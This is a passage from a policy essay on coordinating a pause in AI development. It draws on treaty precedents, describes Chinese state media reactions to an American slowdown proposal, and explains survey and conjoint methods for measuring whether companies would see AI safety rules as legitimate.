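The delay and the fund therefore better explain why poorer countries joined than why the United States led. On ozone, the United States resembled a leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model that faces enough danger to slow down on its own.

In 2016, the parties extended the Montreal Protocol to another group of chemicals, again with later deadlines for developing countries. The US Senate approved the extension in 2022 by 69 to 27, but also declared, with no votes against, that China should no longer count as a developing country. This suggests that senators who could accept a delay for poorer countries did not want to give one to their main rival.

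### Using these arrangements for companies

The ozone treaty's structure would suit some AI safety rules well. For example, firm L might have to admit embedded evaluators in January and firm F a year later, with L paying part of F's costs. But for a pause, the firms' start dates would have to be much closer together. If L stopped work while F, which is 180 days behind, was allowed to continue for a year, F would be about six months ahead when its own pause began.

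Compensation is also harder to design for AI because some safety work advances capabilities, as Blomquist and colleagues point out. A leader that shares its safety methods may therefore speed up the follower it is trying to slow down, whereas giving a factory money for new refrigerants did not make it a threat to its neighbours.

Limits on companies have a large advantage over limits on states because a government can make companies obey. Japan could withdraw from the naval treaty, an option Anthropic would not have under a federal law. Congress can also tax a leader to compensate a follower, whereas the parties to Kyoto had no world government to do this. But companies can lobby the government that sets the rule or move some of their work abroad, and they can go bankrupt while waiting for a restriction to end.

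AI companies also change rank much faster than navies did. Battleships took years to build, so a ratio agreed in 1922 still described the main fleets fairly well several years later. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in one year. Any ratio between AI developers would need frequent revision, and each revision would reopen the argument about who should have the larger share.

Status probably matters less to companies than to states, since a firm's owners can get rich in second place. It still matters, because developers compete for researchers who want to work at the best laboratory, but a trailing developer that objects to a permanent ratio will usually have a financial reason as well. Reciprocity should carry over more directly to AI developers. Carter and Brezhnev each kept to limits that the other could abandon, and two developers could do the same if each could see what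 the other was doing.

### How Chinese state media received the American proposals

When Chinese developers are included, AI pacing becomes a negotiation between states again. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei's essay of September 12 proposed an eventual agreement with authoritarian governments and asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". Amodei also wanted tighter security for model weights and a crackdown on distillation, the training of a model on another model's outputs.

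Two days later, the state-backed newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial covered by The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Its main accusation was that Amodei wanted to strangle Chinese AI first, to widen the gap, and only then negotiate a slowdown, according to La Opinión's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE.UU* (2026). Global Times also argued that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI, as NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* (2026) reports.

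China Daily, another state newspaper, compared the American companies to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. It wrote that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global," as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*.

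Some of this criticism resembles Japan's complaint about the ratio, since the newspapers objected to China's place in the arrangement as much as to any particular limit. But the American proposal compares poorly with the 1922 agreement. Hughes offered to scrap more ships than any other country would, and the United States restricted its Pacific bases to win Japan's agreement. Amodei's plan would have American companies slow down, but it also included measures meant to hold China back and offered China nothing in exchange for accepting them.

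Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China did not slow down too. His reason for the plan was that a longer American lead would make that less dangerous. The plan makes sense as insurance against China's refusal, but it also makes a refusal more likely.

State newspapers might have attacked any American plan, and their editorials do not show what Chinese officials would accept in private. China Daily also wrote that China and the United States should cooperate where neither could manage the consequences alone, and it welcomed a planned dialogue on AI safety. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese standards authorities have warned that AI may go beyond human control.

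Negotiators would still have to choose a limit. China could object to an equal percentage cut in research compute, just as Japan objected to the 5:3 ratio. President Trump would be unlikely to accept an equal absolute cap, which would mainly constrain American companies. Judging by the Senate's 2022 vote on China, Washington would find it even harder to accept the Montreal Protocol's solution of a later deadline for one side.

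## How the perceived legitimacy of safety rules is measured

Perceived legitimacy is the belief that a rule, and whoever made it, deserves obedience even from those who lose by it. Researchers can measure it fairly directly by asking people. Senate votes and newspaper editorials are reactions to a whole proposal, so they are poor evidence for a negotiator who wants to know which of two terms people will accept, such as an equal cut or a later deadline.

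### What legitimacy adds to fairness and trust

In *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), the sociologist Mark Suchman defined legitimacy as a general perception that what an organisation does is desirable, proper or appropriate by a society's norms. He distinguished three kinds, which Reinecke and Bommel summarize. An organisation has moral legitimacy if people judge that it is doing the right thing, and pragmatic legitimacy if they expect to gain from it. It has cognitive legitimacy if they take it for granted, much as hardly anyone asks why a new medicine needs approval. Rules for AI are too new to be taken for granted in this way. If a small developer supports an exemption because it saves $50 million, the rule has only pragmatic legitimacy for that developer, which will probably stop supporting the rule when the exemption ends.

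Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009), in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs*, use a narrower definition that is more helpful here. They define value-based legitimacy as a sense of obligation to obey an authority, and behavioural legitimacy as the obedience that follows from that obligation. Jonas Tallberg and Michael Zürn adapted the idea to international bodies in *The Legitimacy and Legitimation of International Organizations* (2019), defining legitimacy as the belief that a body exercises its authority appropriately. A government can hold this belief about a body and still dislike one of its decisions.

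Suppose a regulator makes the invented leader L and follower F wait 60 days before using a new model for research. An employee of F could hold any of these views without holding the others:

| What a researcher might measure | What the employee would say |
|---|---|
| Fairness | "The wait asks the right amount of each company." |
| Trust | "The regulator is competent and means well." |
| Approval | "I'm glad we have this rule." |
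| Compliance | "We waited 60 days." |
| Legitimacy | "We ought to wait, although I opposed the rule." |

F's compliance or approval doesn't necessarily show that it considers a rule legitimate. F might comply only because it fears a fine, or approve only because the wait hurts L more. Trust isn't enough either. Levi (2019) argues that being trustworthy is at best a necessary condition for an authority to seem legitimate. A very competent company could write an excellent pacing rule, and its rivals could still deny that it had any right to bind them.

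A survey also measures only what people perceive. *Legitimacy in the Literature* (Stephens, 2025) distinguishes an action that people believe meets their standards from one that does. A rule that the leading developers quietly wrote to suit themselves could get a high score until somebody found out. Levi and colleagues add that governments often win support for morally dubious laws, so a high score does not show that a rule is good.

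*Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) reviews political scientists' accounts of where legitimacy comes from. A rule has input legitimacy if the people entitled to decide made it, which in a democracy means voters and those they elect. It has output legitimacy if it solves the problem it is meant to address. Later writers added throughput legitimacy, which depends on how officials make and apply the rule.

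Much of the criticism of Amodei's pacing plan concerned input legitimacy. Karpf objected that the call came from the company currently winning the race, and a formula more generous to followers would not have answered that objection. Bellamy complained that a freeze preserves the leader's position, which is a concern about output legitimacy that a different formula might well address. Equal-action rules probably have an advantage in throughput legitimacy, because outsiders can more easily check that a regulator has applied them evenly.

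### Survey questions about obedience

Levi and colleagues used a 2005 survey of about 23,000 people in 18 African countries to measure perceived legitimacy. Respondents said how far they agreed that "the tax department always has the right to make people pay taxes", and answered similar questions about the police and the courts. The researchers classified each answer as either accepting the authority or not. An average respondent had a 74% chance of accepting the tax department's authority, 78% for the courts and 82% for the police.

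They compared these answers with what respondents thought of their government. The figures below show how much more likely respondents with the most favourable view of their government were to accept an authority than those with the least favourable view.

| | Tax department | Police | Courts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government is honest and enforces the law | 16 points | 16 points | 20 points | 17 points |
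| Government treats people and ethnic groups fairly | 11 points | 8 points | 6 points | 8 points |
| Household never went without food that year | 3 points | 1 point | 2 points | 2 points |

Honest and effective enforcement mattered about twice as much as fair treatment. If AI companies are at all similar, a follower may care more about whether the regulator will catch a leader that cheats than about the exact burden-sharing formula.

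The survey had separate questions about whether the government would enforce the law against ordinary people and against top officials. The odds of accepting an authority were roughly 20% to 30% higher among people who thought top officials would face enforcement, even after controlling for their views about enforcement against ordinary people. People seem to find a rule easier to accept if it also binds the powerful. A rule can do that without treating everyone the same, as with a tax that takes more from the rich.

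The evidence is correlational, so people may believe that the tax department's staff are honest because they already respect the department. Levi and colleagues also had no data on whether respondents paid their taxes, so they measured the sense of obligation but not obedience.

A study of AI rules would normally use several questions, because people misread single ones. It might ask whether developers should obey a safety agency's rules when they disagree with them, whether the agency has the right to delay a new model, and whether a developer that argued against a rule should still follow it. A common check on such a scale is Cronbach's alpha, which rises with the number of questions, *k*, and the average correlation between the answers, *r*:

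α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Three questions whose answers have an average correlation of 0.5 give a standardized Cronbach's alpha of 0.75, and many researchers accept anything above 0.7. Six questions with the same average correlation would give 0.86. A high alpha shows that the answers are correlated, but this might be because every question measures whether people like the agency rather than whether they consider its rules legitimate.

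One way to separate a rule's legitimacy from its popularity is to ask its opponents whether developers should obey it anyway. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 respondents approve of a 60-day wait and 400 oppose it, and that 250 of the opponents think developers should still obey it. The rule has 60% approval, but the better measure of its legitimacy is the 62.5% of opponents who think developers should obey it. A rule with 80% approval might be obeyed less if all its opponents felt free to ignore it, especially if those opponents ran AI companies.

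### Changing one detail, or several

People are not always good at explaining why they find a rule acceptable. A vignette experiment avoids relying on their explanations by randomly assigning them to read slightly different versions of a short story. Half the respondents might read that Congress has imposed a 60-day wait on an AI developer, and the other half that an industry body has. If 70% of the first group and 55% of the second think the developer should obey, the 15-point difference is due to who made the rule, apart from chance.

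The explanation may still be wrong, because readers might assume that Congress would fine offenders and that an industry body would not. The 15 points would then partly reflect expected enforcement. The story could specify the penalties, but it would then test only one combination of rule-maker and penalty.

Conjoint experiments, which came from psychology and marketing, vary several features at once. Respondents see two packages side by side, choose one, and repeat this with new pairs. A computer sets each feature at random. An invented experiment on AI rules could use three features:

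- The burden is identical for every developer, proportional to its resources, or identical for large developers with small ones exempt.
- The rule-maker is an industry body or Congress.
- Enforcement means fines, or there are no penalties.

These make twelve packages. The usual way to analyse the choices is to estimate the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, introduced in 2014. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) describes it as the average change in the probability that people choose a package when one feature changes and the others stay fixed. In symbols, the AMCE of changing a feature from ℓ₀ to ℓ is

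AMCE = Σ π(*a*) × [*Ȳ*(ℓ, *a*) − *Ȳ*(ℓ₀, *a*)]

Here *a* is a combination of the other features, and π(*a*) is how often that combination appears. *Ȳ*(ℓ, *a*) is the probability that people choose a package with ℓ and *a*, averaged over respondents and the packages it could be compared with. The sum runs over every combination *a*.

Suppose the experiment produced these results:

| Rule-maker and enforcement | Identical burden | Proportional burden | Small firms exempt |
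|---|---|---|---|
| Industry body, no penalties | 36% | 32% | 36% |
| Industry body, fines | 44% | 48% | 48% |
| Congress, no penalties | 46% | 58% | 56% |
| Congress, fines | 54% | 74% | 68% |
| Average | 45% | 53% | 52% |

Moving from an identical to a proportional burden changes the four percentages by −4, +4, +12 and +20 points. Each combination appears equally often, so the AMCE is the average of these changes, 8 percentage points. Because the computer assigns the features at random, a researcher can estimate the AMCE by subtracting one column's average, called a marginal mean, from the other's.

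### Reading an effect of eight points

A proportional burden makes people 8 points more likely to choose a package than an identical burden does, on average across these rule-makers and penalties. With 1,000 respondents who each compare five pairs, the margin of error would be about 2.4 points, or somewhat more because each person answers several times. The 8-point difference is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but the 1-point difference between a proportional burden and an exemption for small firms could easily be.

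A positive average effect does not show that most people prefer proportional burdens, because the AMCE combines how many people hold a preference with how strongly they hold it. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) warns about this problem. Suppose 60 of 100 respondents mildly prefer identical burdens, so a proportional burden makes them 10 points less likely to choose a package. The other 40 strongly prefer proportional burdens, which make them 35 points more likely to choose one. The average effect is 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 35, which is again +8 points, although a majority prefers identical burdens.

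*Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2023) defends the average marginal component effect (AMCE) as a meaningful summary of what voters want. It argues that voters choose between whole candidates, so a minority that cares intensely about one issue can decide an election while a mildly opposed majority votes on something else. That is a good defence when Congress is choosing between complete bills, but it would not support a company's claim, to a court or a newspaper, that "most Americans" thought its rule was fair.

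The average also hides the top row of the table, where a proportional burden makes packages from an industry body without penalties less popular. Respondents might suspect that such a body would adjust the formula to suit its largest members. If half of all packages had come from such a body, and the percentages had stayed the same, the AMCE would have been only 4 points. The researcher's choice of packages can therefore halve the AMCE even when respondents' preferences stay the same.

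*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* points out that effects measured on the same scale don't show how much of one feature people would give up for another. In this example, fines raise the average by 12 points, from 44% to 56%, but that doesn't mean people would give up two-thirds of the fines in return for a proportional burden.

An 8-point effect also doesn't show that people accept either rule, because respondents have to choose one package even if they think both are terrible. A researcher can add a question about how respondents would vote on each package separately, but a vote measures only approval. To measure legitimacy, the researcher would have to ask whether a developer that disliked the chosen rule ought to obey it.

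### How people would share the cost of cutting emissions

The best evidence on burden-sharing comes from climate policy. *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation* (Bechtel and Scheve, 2012) reports a conjoint experiment with 2,000 people each in France, Germany and Britain and 2,500 in the United States. The paper is an early version of *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design* (2013). Each respondent saw four pairs of climate agreements and chose one from each pair. The agreements differed in their cost to an average household, how countries would divide the cost, how many countries would join, what share of emissions those countries produced, who would monitor them and what would happen to a country that missed its target.

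| Change to the agreement | Effect on the chance that people choose it |
|---|---|
| Cost rises from 0.5% to 1% of GDP | −10 points |
| Countries pay in proportion to current emissions, instead of only rich countries paying | +5 to 7 points |
| 80 countries join instead of 20 | +9 points |
| 160 countries join instead of 20 | +15 points |
| A high penalty for missing the target, instead of none | −5 points |

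People cared most about their own costs. A cost of 1% of GDP meant $107 a month for an average American household. But they also cared about how countries would divide the total. Rules that made rich countries pay more than poor ones, divided the cost by current emissions, or divided it by past emissions were about equally popular. The least popular rule was that poor countries would pay nothing.

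For AI, this suggests that a rule requiring less of a small developer may be more acceptable than one exempting it entirely. A weakness of the comparison is that all four countries are rich, so the respondents were on the side that would have borne the burden of the exemption. Employees of a leading AI company might answer the same way, but employees of an exempt company might not.

The preference for wide participation seems to support those who want every developer bound. Bechtel and Scheve divided respondents in two ways to look for the reason. In one exercise, respondents decided how much to give another gift card winner, depending on what that winner gave them. Those whose gifts depended more on the other person's were almost twice as sensitive to how many countries joined, which suggests that reciprocity matters. But people who already supported costly climate cooperation were also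 more sensitive. Raising the number of countries from 20 to 160 made them 20 percentage points more likely to choose an agreement, compared with 9 points for everyone else. These supporters presumably expected a larger agreement to work better.

So people may object to an exemption because it seems unfair or because it leaves a danger uncovered. A proportional rule that still covers every dangerous model would fully resolve the objection about danger. It would resolve the objection about fairness only for people who accept that a smaller action can be an equal sacrifice.

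Respondents also preferred an independent commission to governments that monitor themselves. In France and Germany they preferred a low penalty to none, while medium and high penalties reduced support overall. If these preferences hold for AI, embedded evaluators should be easy to defend as part of a safety rule, while fines large enough to deter Anthropic may be harder to defend. But voters would not pay those fines themselves, so they may mind them less.

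An agreement can have popular features and still lack majority support. HuffPost's *How Can Countries Make Progress on Global Climate Policy?* notes that a better design wins a majority only if support is high enough to begin with. In the United States, a set of design changes raised support for an agreement from 29% to 47%, still short of a majority.

### The pull of self-interest

In *A Fair Share* (2010; journal version 2013), Carlsson, Kataria and colleagues studied both sides of a dispute over how to share the cost of cutting carbon dioxide emissions. They surveyed 909 Americans and 1,264 people in four Chinese cities in late 2009. Respondents had to assume that the world had already agreed to cut emissions by 60%. They chose between rules for sharing the cost, each with a price for their own household. Because the total cut was fixed, their answers could not reflect different views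 about how much to cut.

The researchers also showed everyone what each rule would mean for four groups of countries. The right-hand columns show how much an average household would pay each year for each rule, compared with the average of all four rules. A negative amount means people would pay to avoid the rule. The Chinese amounts are in dollars adjusted for local prices.

| Countries pay according to | Share paid by the group that includes the US | Share paid by the group that includes China | Value to Americans | Value to Chinese respondents |
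|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past emissions | 67% | 18% | −$9 | $141 |
| Emissions above an equal allowance per person | 55% | 38% | −$22 | −$78 |
| Income | 47% | 29% | $9 | $90 |
| Current emissions | 42% | 40% | $22 | −$154 |

Chinese respondents' order of preference exactly matched the rules' cost to China, from least to most expensive. Americans did almost the same, but they liked the allowance per person even less than the rule based on past emissions, although the past-emissions rule would have cost their country more. Each side could defend its favourite with a respectable principle, which makes the bias harder to see. People may have sincerely believed in whichever principle helped them.

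Education did not reduce the bias. Americans with a university degree valued the rule that was cheapest for the United States at $34 a year, compared with $16 for other Americans. More sophisticated people may be better at working out which rule favours them, and the staff of AI companies are unusually sophisticated. A survey of developers would probably find that L's employees favour identical percentage cuts and F's employees favour absolute caps, much as the students in Reuben and Riedl's experiment disagreed when some of them gained more from the common pot.

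Chinese respondents also cared much more than Americans about the choice of rule. They would have paid about $295 a year to get their favourite rule instead of their least favourite, compared with $44 for Americans. In the same survey, they valued the 60% cut itself at about $100 a year. Carlsson and colleagues thought the $295 seemed high, at around 2% of household income, and suggested that the respondents had unreported income or doubted that the government could collect the money. Even if the true figure was half as large, the Chinese respondents cared more about how countries shared the burden than about the cut.

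Both groups' second choice was to share the cost according to income, which spared each from having to accept the other's first choice. This is the most useful result for AI because the rule makes the burden proportional. A safety charge based on revenue might have a similar appeal as a compromise between L's preference for a flat fee and F's preference for an exemption.

The figures are old, and preferences change. Resources' *Climate Consensus across Continents* reports that Americans, Chinese and Swedes were all willing to pay more for climate action in 2019 than in 2009. It also reports that views in the three countries had become more alike, though opinion within each had become more polarized. Opinions about AI could change faster because the technology is changing faster.

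### Surveys about AI rules

Poll questions about slowing AI typically don't specify which company would slow down or what the person answering would give up. In spring 2025, Gallup asked American adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. About 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. The result shows that safety rules were popular, but not whether people preferred an equal or a proportional rule, because the question didn't distinguish between them.

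Adding a price would probably reduce that support. *Building mass support for global pandemic recovery efforts in the United States* measured Americans' support for agreements to vaccinate the world against COVID-19. They were 7 points less likely to choose an agreement that cost each household $5 than one that cost $1, and 18 points less likely to choose one that cost $20. These sums are small compared with $107 a month. A user who likes the idea of pacing may like it less if it means a more expensive subscription or a longer wait for a better model.

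Conjoint experiments can build such trade-offs into the choices they offer respondents. In the largest recent one on this subject, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 14,239 respondents each compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, or 256,302 proposals in all. Among other things, the experiment compares an emphasis on safety with an emphasis on innovation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* reports both marginal means and average marginal component effects (AMCEs), and estimates each separately for different groups of respondents.

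With that many answers, chance is a minor problem. If a feature had two equally common versions, the margin of error for the difference between them would be about 0.4 points, before allowing for the survey's weights and repeated answers by the same people. A difference of 1 point could be clearly real but too small to matter to a legislator. A large sample also doesn't show whether people would hold the same view after hearing a month of arguments from the companies concerned.

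### When obedience costs something

Answering a survey is free, so some researchers observe what people do when obeying a rule costs them money. Engel describes a laboratory experiment he published with Luigi Mittone and Azzurra Morreale in 2024. Participants earned money through a tedious task and were supposed to pay 30% of it in tax, which went to one or more of ten organisations. They could give up some of their earnings to have the recipient chosen by vote instead of at random.

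There were three kinds of vote: all the money went to the most popular organisation, the three most popular shared it, or each organisation received more money the more votes it got. Participants paid more for a vote that gave them more personal influence, and also paid their taxes more faithfully. This looks like strong evidence that people want a say for its own sake.

The researchers also asked which organisations participants expected others to choose. Most expected, correctly, that they would find others' choices acceptable. Engel therefore concludes that participants valued the vote mainly as a way to send the money where they wanted. A small AI developer that demands a seat on a standards body may likewise care more about getting a better formula than about taking part. If it takes part but gets a bad formula, its support may not last.

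*Institutions and Behavior* (2010), by Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman, reports more direct evidence that voting changes behaviour. Participants played a prisoner's dilemma and voted on whether to introduce a fine that made cheating less attractive. A computer then randomly determined whether to follow the vote or set the rule itself. Players could therefore face the same fine either because their group had chosen it or because the computer had imposed it.

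The fine increased cooperation more when the group had chosen it. This held among people who had voted the same way, so it wasn't only because cooperative people vote for fines. A vote may make a rule feel more binding, or a successful vote may show players that others want to cooperate, so they expect more cooperation in return. That expectation could be useful among developers even if none of them feels obliged to follow the rule, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model a firm may be willing to pace only if it expects its rival to pace too.

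Surveys can also test whether people value a procedure apart from its results. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* examines this question and shows how to interpret a finding of no difference. Before collecting data, the researchers set the largest change in an effect that they would consider negligible. If that limit were 3 points in a study of AI rules, a confidence interval from −2 to +2 points would be good evidence that nothing important had changed. An interval from −5 to +6 would also be statistically insignificant, but the study would be too small to rule out an important change.

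### Whose opinion matters, and for what

Public surveys are the right evidence on whether Congress could pass a safety rule and keep it, because legislators need a rule that the public will accept. They don't show whether developers would obey the rule willingly, which depends on the people who run those companies and work for them. A rule could be very popular with voters even if every trailing developer regarded it as a trick to protect the leading one.

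Employees may matter most for detecting breaches, because they can see whether a colleague has used a new model before the end of a waiting period. Suppose L would gain $500 million by breaking the rule. If the chance of being caught is 20%, only a penalty of more than $2.5 billion would deter it. If employees think the rule ought to be obeyed and report breaches, the chance might rise to 50%, and any penalty above $1 billion would be enough. Both penalties are far above New York's maximum fine of $3 million, so most of the deterrence would have to come from the risk of L damaging its reputation and losing staff.

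The "Pacing the Frontier" letter already provides some behavioural evidence about employees. Those who signed it would presumably welcome a common effort, but they had not yet seen a rule requiring their own company to wait longer than its rivals.

Governments are a separate audience from the public, so even a good survey of the Chinese public would not settle what a Chinese official would do. The official might accept a limit set by a body in which China had a vote but reject the same limit if it came from the US government.

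A rule can be legitimate without being credible. Suppose the public, the developers and their staff all agreed that a voluntary 90-day wait was fair and that everyone ought to observe it. The leading developer might still break it if a rival were a month from overtaking it. The reverse can also happen. Japan kept to its naval ratio for over a decade even though many of its officers hated it.

Still, each can strengthen the other. Levi and colleagues point out that a government people regard as legitimate can spend less on monitoring and coercion. Engel describes the opposite process: people who would normally obey a rule become less willing to when they see others get away with breaking it. A proportional rule could be fairer in design than an equal one and still lose its legitimacy faster if followers could not tell whether the leader had done its share. Regular reports from an evaluator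 both sides trust would probably do more to prevent this than a better formula.

### An experiment on developers' burdens

Climate surveys cannot show directly how people would divide a burden between Anthropic and DeepSeek, because in those surveys countries pay and respondents expect to bear part of the cost themselves. A conjoint experiment about companies could adapt the design of *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, in which each scenario combined costly policies in the respondent's own country with policies in other major economies.

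In the AI version, each rule would make the leader and the follower wait before using a new model for research. Each company's wait would be 30, 60 or 90 days, chosen separately at random. Three of the nine combinations would treat the companies identically. If people cared only about how long each company had to wait, and the two effects added up, they would choose identical rules exactly as often as unequal ones on average. Any extra support for identical rules would therefore be support for equality itself.

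Half the respondents would also see what each wait would cost, for example 1% of the leader's annual revenue and 5% of the follower's. Hauser, Kraft-Todd and colleagues found that people treated the rich too kindly when they could not see who was rich, so showing the costs might change respondents' answers considerably. If identical waits were popular only among respondents who had not seen the costs, those respondents would have been judging companies by the length of the wait because they did not know how much revenue each company gave up. Publishing the costs might then be enough to make a proportional rule acceptable.

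After each choice, respondents would say whether a developer that had opposed the chosen rule should still obey it, and how likely the leader would be to keep to the rule if a rival were about to overtake the leader. The choice would measure approval, the first answer legitimacy, and the second credibility. Respondents might well think that identical waits were more legitimate but that the leader was no more likely to observe them.

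If each person compared four pairs, about 1,225 people would be enough to detect a 3-point preference for equality four times out of five, though it would be safer to recruit more to allow for repeated answers from the same person. Running the same experiment with employees of leading and trailing developers would be harder. With 200 employees, it could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more. That could be enough, because self-interest produced very large differences between Americans and Chinese and might do the same between the staff of L and F. Randomly telling some employees that their company was the leader in the scenario, and others that it was the follower, would show how much their idea of fairness depended on their company's position.
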